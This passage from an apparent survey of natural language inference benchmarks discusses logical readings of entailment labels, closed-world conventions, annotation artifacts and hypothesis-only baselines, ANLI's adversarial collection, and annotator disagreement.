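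The strict conditional fixes this by requiring the connection to hold in every possible world, as the definition of semantic entailment does. "It is raining" and "Paris is windy" are now neutral, because some possible worlds with rain have wind in Paris and others don't. But an impossible premise, such as "The glass is full and empty", isn't true in any possible world, so it is never true alongside a hypothesis, whether that hypothesis is true or false. It therefore both entails and contradicts every hypothesis, and a benchmark with one gold label per pair can't record both.

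Existential import adds the condition that the premise must be possible. (The name comes from traditional logic, in which "Every S is P" implies that there is at least one S.) With this condition, no pair can have two labels. If p is true in some possible world, then h is either true there, which rules out contradiction, or false there, which rules out entailment. Any pair with an impossible premise is labelled neutral, which has the odd result that an impossible sentence no longer entails itself.

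The choice of reading also determines which labels follow from other labels:

| Rule | Material | Strict | Existential import |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pair is both an entailment and a contradiction | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| If p contradicts h, then h contradicts p | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| If p contradicts h, then h doesn't entail p | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| If p entails h, then h doesn't contradict p | Fails | Fails | Holds |
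| If p is neutral towards h, then h doesn't contradict p | Holds (there are no neutral pairs) | Holds | Fails |
| If p entails h and h entails k, then p entails k | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Contradiction isn't symmetric under existential import. On the strict reading, p contradicts h if they are never true together, so their order doesn't matter. Existential import also requires that the premise can be true. For example, the premise "A man is asleep" contradicts the hypothesis "A married bachelor is asleep". If we swap them, the premise is impossible, so the pair is neutral.

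All the differences between the last two columns arise this way. If every sentence involved describes something possible, the strict conditional and existential import give the same label to every pair.

### What happened when the sentences were swapped

Blanck and colleagues wanted to know which reading of the labels a system learns from SNLI. They took a version of RoBERTa that had recently been among the best on SNLI and trained it on the dataset after replacing 75,000 of the training pairs with new ones written by a DeepSeek model. They then built new pairs from old ones by swapping premise and hypothesis or by linking two pairs that shared a sentence. If the system's labels follow a reading, its answers on the old pairs should constrain its answers on the new ones.

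One test used 3,023 SNLI contradictions that the system had labelled correctly. When the sentences were swapped, the system answered contradiction for 79.5 percent, neutral for 20.1 percent and entailment for 0.4 percent. The strict conditional predicts contradiction, which fits 79.5 percent of the answers. Existential import predicts only that the answer won't be entailment, which fits 99.6 percent. From this and similar results, Blanck and colleagues conclude that existential import fits the system's answers better, though they say they can't yet fully separate the two readings.

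These two scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. The strict conditional predicts a single label, while existential import only rules one out, so random guesses among the three labels would match them 33 and 67 percent of the time, respectively. Existential import couldn't have scored lower than the strict conditional, because every answer that counts as a success for the strict conditional here also counts as one for existential import.

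The two readings disagree about a swapped contradiction only if the original hypothesis was impossible. Most of SNLI's false captions describe scenes that are possible but don't match the photo, such as a woman sleeping or pets on a couch. Both readings predict that these pairs remain contradictions when swapped. The 20.1 percent of neutral answers are therefore evidence against both readings, unless something else about the pairs changed when Blanck and colleagues swapped the sentences.

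In many cases, swapping the premise and hypothesis did change how they would be interpreted. For example, one SNLI premise is "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country", and its hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". "The man" refers to the inspector, and all five annotators chose contradiction. After the swap, "The man is sleeping" comes first. English speakers normally use "a man" to introduce somebody new, so the sentences now seem to describe two men, and neutral is a sensible answer.

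Blanck and colleagues examined 100 swapped pairs by hand, 50 that the system had labelled contradiction and 50 that it had labelled neutral. They found this backwards use of "the" and "a" in 25 of the neutral pairs but only 8 of the contradictions. Combined with the overall percentages, these counts suggest that the system answered neutral for roughly 44 percent of swapped pairs with this wording and roughly 13 percent of the rest, though the samples are small. In another 7 of the neutral pairs, neutral was defensible in both directions, which makes the original gold label doubtful.

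The result also depends on the training data. When Blanck and colleagues replaced the DeepSeek pairs with ones written by Meta's Llama 3.3, the share of swapped contradictions labelled contradiction rose from 79.5 to 87.3 percent. Both sets of pairs came from the same instructions, so they probably express the same logical relations.

Other rules allow a fairer comparison because each excludes one label. The system's labels satisfied "if p entails h, then h doesn't contradict p", which holds only under existential import, in 97.6 percent of cases. They satisfied "if p is neutral towards h, then h doesn't contradict p", which holds only under the strict conditional, in 91.3 percent. The difference is in the direction Blanck and colleagues claim. But for sentences that could be true, both rules hold on both readings, so it may only show that the system makes more mistakes on swapped neutral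 pairs.

Even high scores on the linked pairs may have little to do with logic. If p entails h and h entails k, then p must entail k on both readings, and the system answered entailment in 96.8 percent of such cases. If p is neutral towards h and h entails k, it follows only that p doesn't contradict k, but the system answered entailment 59 percent of the time. Blanck and colleagues notice that a hypothesis that is entailed in one pair tends to get the same label in the next. This could happen if the wording of the hypothesis reveals the label, a known side effect of how SNLI's workers wrote their captions (see the next section).

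People's judgements don't always match the labels predicted by chaining either. Two of the three authors labelled 20 linked pairs without knowing what the rules predicted, and their agreed label differed from the prediction in 5 of them. In one of these, the premise describes boys stretching their legs on a gym floor while sitting in a circle, and the hypothesis is "The group is sitting down quietly". The earlier labels implied a contradiction, but both annotators chose neutral. Entailments can be chained under every logical reading discussed here, so failures like this suggest that at least some SNLI labels record probable inferences, which become less certain when chained.

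An experiment to distinguish the strict conditional from existential import would need impossible premises, such as a man who is standing and not standing, which annotators would probably find baffling. The practical choice for most builders is to adopt existential import, because it gives each pair exactly one label, and to leave out impossible premises. Contradiction is then symmetric as long as the hypotheses are possible too.

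### Two meanings of neutral

On all three readings, neutral is the label left over when the other two don't apply. Annotators may have more than one reason for choosing it. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, separate two:

- **True neutral:** the annotator finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction.
- **Conflicting neutral:** the annotator finds strong reasons for both.

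Nighojkar and colleagues' example of a conflicting neutral is an SNLI item in which annotators had to judge whether two people who are embracing face the same way. People who hug normally face in opposite directions, but one could be hugging the other from behind. The annotators' votes were so divided that Bowman and colleagues gave the item no gold label, which excluded it from training and evaluation. Nighojkar and colleagues think it should count as neutral, but as a different kind of neutral from an item on which everybody agrees.

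The distinction is useful, but the hug example doesn't illustrate it well. The premise can be true whether or not the two people face the same way, so the pair is neutral in the ordinary logical sense. Annotators who chose another label had probably pictured one particular hug.

Readers can disagree about a label because a word is ambiguous. *Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents inference problems about sentences from the abstracts of papers in category theory, a branch of mathematics. One premise states that some axioms "resemble those for monoidal Abelian categories", and the hypothesis is that they are the axioms for those categories. Some people take "resemble" to mean "are almost equal to", and others take it to imply "but are not the same as". One reader may therefore choose entailment and another contradiction, without either thinking that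 information is missing. To resolve this case, the reader needs to know what the writer meant, whereas more facts about the axioms would resolve a true neutral.

Nighojkar and colleagues knew of no dataset whose annotators had been asked for their reasons, so they used votes as a substitute. They treated neutral items with high agreement as true neutrals and those with low agreement as conflicting ones. They acknowledge that this substitute is imperfect. Five people who all see both readings of an ambiguous sentence might vote neutral, and the item would then be wrongly treated as a true neutral.

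To test the idea, they trained five language models on SNLI and MultiNLI with four labels instead of three. Three schemes each split one label (neutral, entailment or contradiction) into high and low agreement, and a fourth put every item with low agreement into a single "disagreement" class. The models did worst with the "disagreement" class every time. This is a good argument against lumping all disputed items together, but a weak one for splitting neutral in particular, since splitting entailment or contradiction also beat the "disagreement" class. The texts of the two kinds of neutral also differed only slightly, with true neutrals averaging 110 characters and conflicting ones 118 in SNLI's development and test data.

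Some researchers have tried to replace the labels with a sliding scale. For the UNLI (Uncertain NLI) dataset, annotators rated SNLI hypotheses from "impossible" to "very likely", but the published data include only the average rating for each item. An average near the middle could come from annotators who all chose the middle or from annotators split between the two ends. Nighojkar and colleagues also found that items labelled neutral in SNLI were spread over the whole scale, with one cluster near the middle and another near zero. They take this as a sign that annotators didn't know where neutral belonged.

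A simpler explanation for part of that spread is that some neutral hypotheses are much more likely than others. Two items each had four neutral votes and one contradiction vote in SNLI. In one, a singer performs on stage and the hypothesis is that a singer is on *American Idol*; its UNLI score is 0.01. In the other, a boy plays in a paddling pool and the hypothesis is that he is cooling off in summer; its score is 0.89. Both hypotheses are neutral in the logical sense because neither is certain or impossible. A scale of likelihood can't replace the label, because "neutral" doesn't mean "50 percent likely". An easy improvement would be to ask annotators who choose neutral whether the text leaves the matter open or has two meanings.

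### Two labels or three

Some benchmarks, like the first RTE competition, merge contradiction and neutral into a single "not entailed" label. Annotators then don't have to separate contradiction from neutral, and the label suits applications such as question answering, where only supported answers matter. But merging also raises the score a program can get by always giving the same answer. Bowman and colleagues merged the labels to compare older programs on several datasets. Always answering "not entailed" would have scored 71 percent on SICK and 66 percent on SNLI, where the best of these programs scored 75 percent.

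Two-way labels also hide a common mistake, which is calling a neutral pair a contradiction. de Paiva and colleagues tested ten language models from 2023 and 2024 on 279 of their mathematical pairs, with equal numbers of each label. Most of the models did worst on neutral pairs. Llama 3 recognised 97 percent of the contradictions and 95 percent of the entailments, but only 48 percent of the neutral pairs. It called 35 percent of the neutral pairs contradictions and 16 percent entailments.

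A two-way test counts only errors about whether a claim is entailed. Rescoring the answers as "entailed" or "not entailed" raises Llama 3's accuracy from 80 to 93 percent and GPT-4's from 89 to 96 percent. The two-way scores alone don't show Llama 3's tendency to treat unsupported claims as false.

One of the disputed pairs shows how the habit can arise. The premise is that, *in the nilpotent case*, a certain mathematical object is known to have a property, and the hypothesis is that the object isn't known to have it. The models labelled the pair a contradiction because they didn't account for the italicised words. The correct label is neutral, because the object could be known to have the property in that special case but not in general.

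A third label also complicates scoring. When de Paiva and colleagues couldn't extract any of the three labels from a model's reply, they counted the reply as neutral, and they say neutral is usually used as a catch-all in NLI. A model that rambles or refuses to answer then gets credit on every neutral item, so it is safer to count such replies as wrong.

### Not provable: false or unknown

When a program generates the problems from facts and rules, nobody has to judge what is likely, but the builder still has to decide what to do with statements that the rules don't prove. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, built a benchmark around this decision. One of their problems has a single fact and a single rule:

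- Fact: Service F passed its unit tests.
- Rule: Any service that has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval may deploy to production.
- Question: May Service F deploy to production?

Nothing in the problem mentions approval for Service F. The gold label comes from a fixed procedure. A program first applies the rules until they yield nothing new. If the statement in question is among the results, it is true, and if the problem explicitly denies it, it is false. In all remaining cases the label depends on a convention stated in the prompt:

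| Convention | Treatment of a statement that is neither derived nor denied | Label for Service F |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Unknown | Unknown |
| Closed world | False | False |
| Local closed world | False if the problem lists the property as fully recorded, otherwise unknown | False if "may deploy" is on the list, otherwise unknown |

Both conventions have everyday uses. If a passenger list doesn't include your name, you aren't booked on the flight, because airlines try to record every passenger. But no one can infer where you were from the fact that a newspaper doesn't mention you.

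The closed-world "false" is not a logical contradiction. The fact and the rule could both be true even if Service F may deploy, perhaps by some other route, so on the strict reading the pair is neutral. "False" requires a further premise, that a service may deploy only if the stated facts and rules establish that it may. Writing that premise into the problem is the same remedy Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis proposed for RTE.

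"False" in a closed world also differs from "False" in the first RTE competition, where a hypothesis and its negation could both be False. In a closed world, if "Service F may deploy" is false, then "Service F may not deploy" is true.

A system can score well without paying any attention to the convention. ClosureBench has 320 scenarios, each presented under all three conventions, which makes 960 problems. In 128 of the scenarios the answer is stated or derivable, so the convention doesn't affect it. Always applying one convention, whatever the prompt asks for, scores 70 percent overall, but never gets all three versions right in any of the other 192 scenarios. (Belardinelli and colleagues report the same zero for a second baseline that scores 90 percent overall. Both figures can't be right, since at least one error in each of 192 scenarios would limit the score to 80 percent.)

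DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of six models tested, answered 94 percent of the problems correctly but got all three versions right in only 77 percent of the scenarios where the convention matters. Its errors were concentrated in the local closed world. It was always right when the answer was "unknown", but when the prompt listed the property as fully recorded, it correctly answered "false" only 62 percent of the time. Llama 4 Maverick got all three versions right in 99 percent of these scenarios, so the problems seem clear.

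RuleTaker's original questions used the closed world. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, regenerated the data under both conventions, partly because some of the original problems contained facts such as "Bob is not red", which are redundant if everything unproved is false anyway. A few sentences from one of their examples show that the closed world can also make statements true:

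- Erin is young.
- If someone is young and not kind then they are big.
- If someone is blue then they are kind.
- If someone is big and young then they are quiet.

In an open world, the statement "Erin is quiet" is unknown, because Erin may or may not be kind. In a closed world, she isn't kind, because nothing proves that she is. The rules then imply that she is big and therefore quiet, so the label is "true". If we add the fact that Erin is blue, the rules imply that she is kind, the proof that she is big no longer works, and the label changes to "false". An extra premise can never cancel a logical entailment, so some of RuleTaker's "true" labels aren't entailments in first-order logic, even though a program computed them from explicit rules.

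Tafjord and colleagues trained a language model on each version, and it answered more than 99 percent of the test questions correctly on both. Models can evidently learn either convention from examples, so a high score doesn't show that a model would recognise which one applies to a new text.

Even in the open-world version, "unknown" doesn't quite mean neutral. Tafjord and colleagues count a statement as true only if it is a given fact or the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are all true, so their rules work only from conditions to conclusion. Suppose that kind people are white and that Gary is not white. It follows that Gary isn't kind, since otherwise he would be white. But no rule has "not kind" as its conclusion, so the procedure can't derive this. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) lists six ProofWriter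 items as having wrong gold labels, including one of this form that is labeled "unknown" when the correct answer is "false".

Such labels are correct if "unknown" means that applying the rules forwards doesn't settle the question, but wrong if it means that neither the statement nor its negation follows in first-order logic. A model that reasons about Gary correctly will lose a point. A builder who wants "unknown" to mean neutral should therefore use a solver for full first-order logic to test both the statement and its negation for each such item.

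## Collecting sentence pairs and checking for clues that give away the label

Even well-defined labels are of little use if a system can guess them without comparing the two sentences. Whether it can depends largely on how the builder obtained the hypotheses, and there are four main ways:

| Source of the hypotheses | Examples | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing text, altered or paired automatically | SICK, SciTail | Nobody writes a sentence with a label in mind | One label dominates |
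| Crowd workers asked for a sentence with a given label | SNLI, MultiNLI | Large, with equal numbers of each label | Workers' habits reveal the label |
| Crowd workers trying to defeat a model | ANLI | Items that a strong model gets wrong | The items may reflect that model's particular weaknesses |
| A language model | Rewritten versions of SNLI | Fast and cheap | One writer's habits run through the whole dataset |

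SciTail pairs statements made from school science questions with sentences from science texts, and people label the pairs afterwards. When people label existing pairs, one label can be much more common than the others. Always choosing the most common label scores 57 percent on SICK and 85 percent on Add-one RTE, a dataset made by inserting or removing adjectives. SNLI avoids this imbalance by having people write one hypothesis for each label, which is a large part of its appeal.

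### How workers reveal the label

Workers who have to write a true, a possible and a false caption for each of many photos need methods that work quickly for almost any photo. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example that contains three such methods. Its premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock while talking to two men.

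- **Entailment:** "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The worker replaced the woman and the men with a vaguer description, which is a safe way to stay true.
- **Neutral:** "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." The worker added a purpose, which a photo can't confirm.
- **Contradiction:** "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The worker used a negation.

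Each method makes certain words more common. In SNLI, entailed hypotheses often contain "outdoors", "animal" or "at least", neutral ones often contain "tall", "sad" or "favorite", and contradictions often contain "nobody", "no" or "sleeping". "Sleeping" contradicts nearly any activity shown in a photo. Even "cat" is a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Length is also a clue, since the median neutral hypothesis has 9 words or punctuation marks, while 60 percent of entailed ones have 7 or fewer.

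Regularities like these are called annotation artifacts. Some may come from the instructions, since the example SNLI's workers saw already used "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick". Artifacts are a problem because the words are unevenly distributed over the labels, even though they don't make any single hypothesis wrong.

### The hypothesis-only test

The standard check for annotation artifacts is a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier that never sees a premise:

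1. Delete the premises from the training and test data.
2. Train an ordinary text classifier to predict the labels from the hypotheses.
3. Measure its accuracy on the test hypotheses.
4. Compare this with the accuracy of always giving the commonest label.
5. If the classifier does better, find out which words or other features are responsible.

Gururangan and colleagues used a simple classifier based only on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It scored 67 percent on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label would score 34 percent. On MultiNLI it scored 54 percent on familiar genres and 52 percent on unfamiliar ones, compared with 35 percent for always choosing the most common label.

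For the last step, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word w and each label l:

PMI(w, l) = log [ p(w, l) / (p(w) × p(l)) ]

Here p(w, l) is the probability that a word and a label occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. The fraction equals p(l | w) / p(l), so PMI measures how much more common the label is when the word is present. For example, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) reports that "sleeping" appeared 1,747 times in about a third of SNLI's training data, and that 84 percent of the hypotheses containing it were contradictions. If the three labels are equally common, the word's PMI with contradiction is the natural logarithm of 0.84 / (1/3), or about 0.92. A word unrelated to the labels would have a PMI of 0.

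Without a correction, rare words would top the list. A word that occurs ten times, always in contradictions, has a PMI of 1.10, though it hardly helps a classifier. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. The rare word is then counted 110 times with contradiction and 100 times with each of the other two labels, so its PMI falls to 0.06, while the PMI of "sleeping" only falls to about 0.83.

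Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets. On six of them, their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. The gains relative to that baseline were largest on SNLI (69 percent against 34) and MultiNLI (55 percent against 35). The classifier gained nothing on SICK and three other datasets, and crowd workers had not written the hypotheses in any of those four.

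A high hypothesis-only score can have causes other than workers' habits. On one dataset, which a program had generated from linguists' annotations, the classifier scored 87 percent, more than the best published system that used both sentences. Many of the hypotheses were like "Mr. Falls was sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can label without a premise by knowing that people are sentient and campaigns aren't. Such a dataset needs hypotheses whose truth depends on the premise. In another dataset, a program had created false hypotheses by swapping in unsuitable words, which produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations". The classifier could exploit the bad grammar, so these hypotheses needed better editing.

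A low hypothesis-only score doesn't prove that a dataset is free of clues either. In SNLI, 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses use only words that appear in the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the others. A system could exploit this by answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis adds no new words. A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect this clue because it doesn't see the premise. Tests such as HANS target it directly (see the section on testing one inference pattern at a time).

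### What a usable clue says about a model

A model that scores 90 percent on SNLI is 57 points above chance, which is about 33 percent. The hypothesis-only classifier, at 67 percent, is 34 points above chance. A model could therefore get 34 of those 57 points, or about 60 percent of its advantage over guessing, without reading the premise.

The model may have got those 34 points that way. But a system that compares the sentences properly will also be right about the woman who isn't taking money for her sticks, so the score can't distinguish the two explanations.

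To find out more, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They then trained three of the best models of the time on the full training data. The strongest of them scored as follows:

| Test set | All items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |
| MultiNLI, familiar genres | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

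Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". The gap of about 20 points suggests some reliance, but "heavily" is harder to justify, because a model that used only the classifier's clues would get nearly all the hard items wrong, and this one got most of them right. Mislabeled items also tend to end up in the hard subset. If a worker wrote an obvious contradiction but the dataset lists it as neutral, the classifier will answer "contradiction" and the item will count as hard. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore score somewhat lower on the hard subset.

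Another approach is to train a model on complete pairs and then hide the premises at test time. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports this experiment for MultiNLI. An older type of neural network still scored 45 percent, so it had evidently learned to use the hypothesis alone. BERT and two similar models fell to 35 percent, the same as always giving the most common label. Their training data contained the same clues, but they didn't use them in this test. They may still use them when a premise is present. They had never seen a pair without a premise in training, so the missing premise may have led them to give one answer every time.

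### Clues in later datasets

Builders have known about the problem since 2018, but Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Single Sentence Label Leakage in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, found that it had not gone away. They trained single-sentence classifiers on ten datasets, using the more powerful language models that had since become available. On average, the classifiers scored 19 points above the commonest label. Some of the results for hypotheses alone:

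| Dataset | How the hypotheses were made | Accuracy | Points above commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | Rules applied to captions | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| CAugNLI | People edited existing sentences to change the label | 39.0 | 5.1 |
| ANLI | Crowd workers tried to defeat a model | 48.2 | 14.7 |
| SNLI, "debiased" | A program generated new pairs to remove known clues | 65.3 | 29.8 |
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote to a label | 71.6 | 37.8 |

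Poliak and colleagues' test had found no leakage in SICK, so a clean result holds only for the classifier that produced it. CAugNLI does well here, but its edited premises also contain clues, and a classifier that saw only those premises scored 8 points higher than always guessing the most common label. The debiased version of SNLI was meant to solve the problem, but Saxon and colleagues suspect that generating its new pairs replaced the original clues with new ones.

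Some clues lie in a sentence's meaning, not just its vocabulary. XNLI consists of MultiNLI-style pairs that people translated from English into 14 other languages. A multilingual model trained only on English hypotheses still scored 55 percent on the translated ones, about 22 points above chance. Banning certain English words wouldn't have prevented the model from doing this.

Deleting the easy items after collection doesn't work well. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a builder removes every contradiction containing "no", the word will appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a clue to those labels. The deleted items may also include useful inferences, such as the step from "dog" to "animal". They suggest balancing the clues across labels, so that "no" is about equally common with all three. This is easier while workers are still writing. For instance, the builder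 can run a hypothesis-only classifier on each new batch and ask for different sentences when it predicts the labels too accurately.

### Hypotheses written by language models

Replacing the workers with a language model made the problem worse in Proebsting and Poliak's tests. They gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023, and had each write new hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training premises. BERT classifiers that saw only these hypotheses scored 86 to 96 percent, compared with 72 percent on the matching portion of SNLI.

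The models repeated themselves far more than the crowd workers did. GPT-4's most common false caption described somebody swimming in a pool, and Mistral's described people sitting on a bench. "Swimming" occurs 16,281 times in GPT-4's training hypotheses, 92 percent of the time in contradictions, and roughly a third of its contradictions mention swimming. A classifier that checked for only ten words scored over 60 percent on each of the three new datasets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

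Checking the labels wouldn't have revealed this. Proebsting and Poliak read 300 pairs from each dataset and agreed with 94 percent of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 93 percent for SNLI. For example, "Two women are swimming in a pool" does contradict a premise about two women hiking. A dataset can be nearly useless as a test of inference even if every label is correct.

A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 88 percent on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on SNLI itself. Language models and people evidently share some habits, such as making true captions generic and adding purposes to neutral ones, and GPT-4 followed them more consistently. Newer models may vary their sentences more, especially if asked to, but the test is easy enough to run on whatever they produce.

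### Hypotheses written to defeat a model

Clues arise because workers take the easiest route, so one remedy is to reject sentences that a model labels correctly. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built ANLI this way in *Adversarial NLI*. A worker read a short passage and wrote a hypothesis to fit a given label. A model then predicted the label, and the worker saw its probabilities. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later rounds. If it was wrong, two other people checked the pair, and a third broke any ties. Only confirmed model errors went into the development and test sets.

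The checking was essential. In the second round, the model disagreed with the writer on 16.6 percent of the hypotheses, but other people confirmed that the model was wrong on only 8.1 percent of all hypotheses, so about half of the apparent successes were doubtful. A writer can easily seem to defeat a correct model by mislabelling a sentence, so a search for model errors also collects labelling mistakes.

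Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, training a stronger model each time. The first was BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The second was a group of RoBERTa models (an improved version of BERT), also trained on the first round's data and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. For the third round, they added the second round's data to the training set and drew passages from news, fiction, court transcripts and other sources as well as Wikipedia. The table shows accuracy on each round's test set, with the score of the model used in that round in bold.

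| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MultiNLI | **0.0** | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa | As above, plus FEVER and round 1 | 68.7 | **19.3** | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa | As above, plus round 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | **20.4** |
| BERT | Everything | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | Everything | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | Everything | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

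(The opponents in rounds 2 and 3 didn't score zero because workers faced a randomly chosen member of the group each time.)

### Harder items or one model's weaknesses?

The table contains evidence for both. BERT wasn't used to collect rounds 2 and 3, yet without ANLI training it scored below chance on them, so at least some of the weaknesses the workers found were not specific to RoBERTa. More ordinary training data doesn't help much. According to *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), adding 600,000 pairs from MultiNLI and FEVER raised a system's accuracy on ANLI by only 0.6 points.

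The comparison between models depends on which one the workers were trying to defeat. When BERT and RoBERTa had the same training data, RoBERTa got nearly half of the round 1 items right, while BERT, the opponent in that round, got none. After training on all the data, RoBERTa led BERT by 16 points on round 1, but by less than 1 point on rounds 2 and 3, where RoBERTa was the opponent. On MultiNLI, its lead was about 5 points. XLNet trailed RoBERTa on MultiNLI but beat it on both later rounds. An adversarial test set is therefore unsuitable for ranking the opponent against other models.

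The scores are also a poor measure of how often a model fails in general. The model that writers tried to fool in round 3 scored only 20 percent on that round's test set because the set kept only the failures. Across all the hypotheses written in that round, the model's label matched the writer's more than 82 percent of the time.

Adversarial writing kept the clues found in SNLI and MultiNLI out of ANLI, but other clues remained. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored at or below chance on every ANLI round. Adding ANLI's hypotheses to the training data raised its scores to 50, 46 and 43 percent on rounds 1, 2 and 3. The round 3 score was within 2 points of the score of the model given both sentences.

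A full model that scores about the same as a hypothesis-only model is not necessarily ignoring the premise. Saxon and colleagues compared two such models item by item on round 3, where the hypothesis-only model scored 48 percent and the full model 50 percent. By their count, both were right on only about 27 percent of the items, close to the 24 percent expected if their successes were unrelated. The two models reached similar scores in largely different ways, which is a good reason not to infer a model's method from its score.

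Language models can now do the worker's job in this procedure. In *VAULT* (2025), Llama 4 Scout writes hypotheses to mislead a RoBERTa classifier, and a filter keeps only pairs whose labels three other language models all accept. This is much cheaper than paying people, but the filter excludes any pair that one of the three models gets wrong, so the remaining pairs can't be a hard test for those models.

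### What ANLI's items require

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2022), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, examined all 3,200 development pairs to find out which inferences had defeated the models. An expert spent several hundred hours tagging each pair with the kinds of inference a person would need to reach the label. A pair could have several tags. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each one:

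| Kind of inference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside facts and judgements of plausibility | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| Numbers, dates and ages | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Basic: negation, "and" and "or", comparison, word meaning and similar | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Wordplay, word order, implicature | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
| Reference: pronouns, names, family relations | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |

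A second expert tagged 300 of the pairs again and agreed on 72 percent of these broad tags, so the percentages are approximate.

Numerical items were only half as common in round 3 as in the first two rounds, seemingly because round 3 added new kinds of text. Across all rounds, numerical items make up 39.7 percent of the Wikipedia pairs, compared with 3.5 percent of those from fiction and 10.5 percent of those from how-to guides. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia and were about 40 percent numerical, so the Wikipedia pairs in round 3 must have been about 40 percent numerical too. Williams and colleagues expected numerical items to become less common because a model that has trained on many of them should be harder to defeat with numbers, but the fall isn't evidence that the models had learned to handle numbers.

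The first row of the table matters most for claims about logic. About 60 percent of the pairs depend on outside facts or plausibility, so ANLI is closer to RTE than to FraCaS. Fewer than 10 percent have the tag for drawing a conclusion from clear premises, and that tag also covers cause and effect. A high score on ANLI would show that a system handles difficult, knowledge-heavy reading, but the system could still be very poor at deduction.

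### Recent scores on ANLI

Developers rarely report ANLI scores for large language models. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3 was the only major model whose release paper gave a score on any NLI benchmark. The study tested six models before they were trained to follow instructions, the largest being Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. With examples in the prompt, the best models reached 80 to 90 percent on some other NLI benchmarks, but none exceeded 70 percent on ANLI's third round.

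In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six smaller open models, with about 4 to 30 billion parameters, on the same round. Without examples, the models' macro-F1, which averages performance over the three labels, ranged from 45.5 to 61.5. The best result with examples was 66.8, from the largest Gemma 3 model. ANLI can therefore still distinguish between small models, but these scores don't show that it is hard for the best systems of 2026, which are far more capable than any model in either experiment.

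A perfect score may not be desirable. One ANLI passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror remake of a 1978 film. The hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old", and the gold label is entailment because both ages were correct when the worker wrote the hypothesis in 2019. A system that correctly calculates the films' ages today will be marked wrong.

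## Handling disagreement between annotators

Most gold labels are majority votes. Five people labelled each pair in the development and test data of SNLI and MultiNLI, and the gold label is the answer that at least three of them chose. Pairs with votes of 5 to 0 and 3 to 2 count equally toward a system's score. The score doesn't show how often an answer marked wrong is one that two of the five people chose, or why those two disagreed with the other three.

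Voting works well when there is one right answer and people occasionally miss it. If each of five annotators independently has an 80 percent chance of giving the right label, at least three of them will do so 94 percent of the time.

Majority voting works badly when people understand a pair differently, because the gold label then depends heavily on which annotators are picked. If 55 percent of all annotators would choose entailment, 40 percent neutral and 5 percent contradiction, five picked at random will produce a majority for entailment 59 percent of the time and a majority for neutral 32 percent of the time. Nearly all the remaining cases will have no majority.

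*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides annotation error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and passing noise such as tiredness. Extra votes average out the noise, and also the tendencies if annotators lean in different directions. They don't help with an item that misleads most people in the same way. If most annotators answered yes to FraCaS problem 065 because they had heard of a Swedish Nobel laureate, the majority label would still be wrong after a hundred more votes.

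Chew and colleagues' framework also covers tasks with no shared correct answer, where each annotator has their own "true" label. Disagreement between competent people who have made no mistake is usually called human label variation.

### Disagreement that more votes don't remove

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement about inference is just noise. They drew 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and the second RTE competition, and showed each pair to 50 crowd workers. The workers moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". Discarding unreliable workers and unusable answers left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

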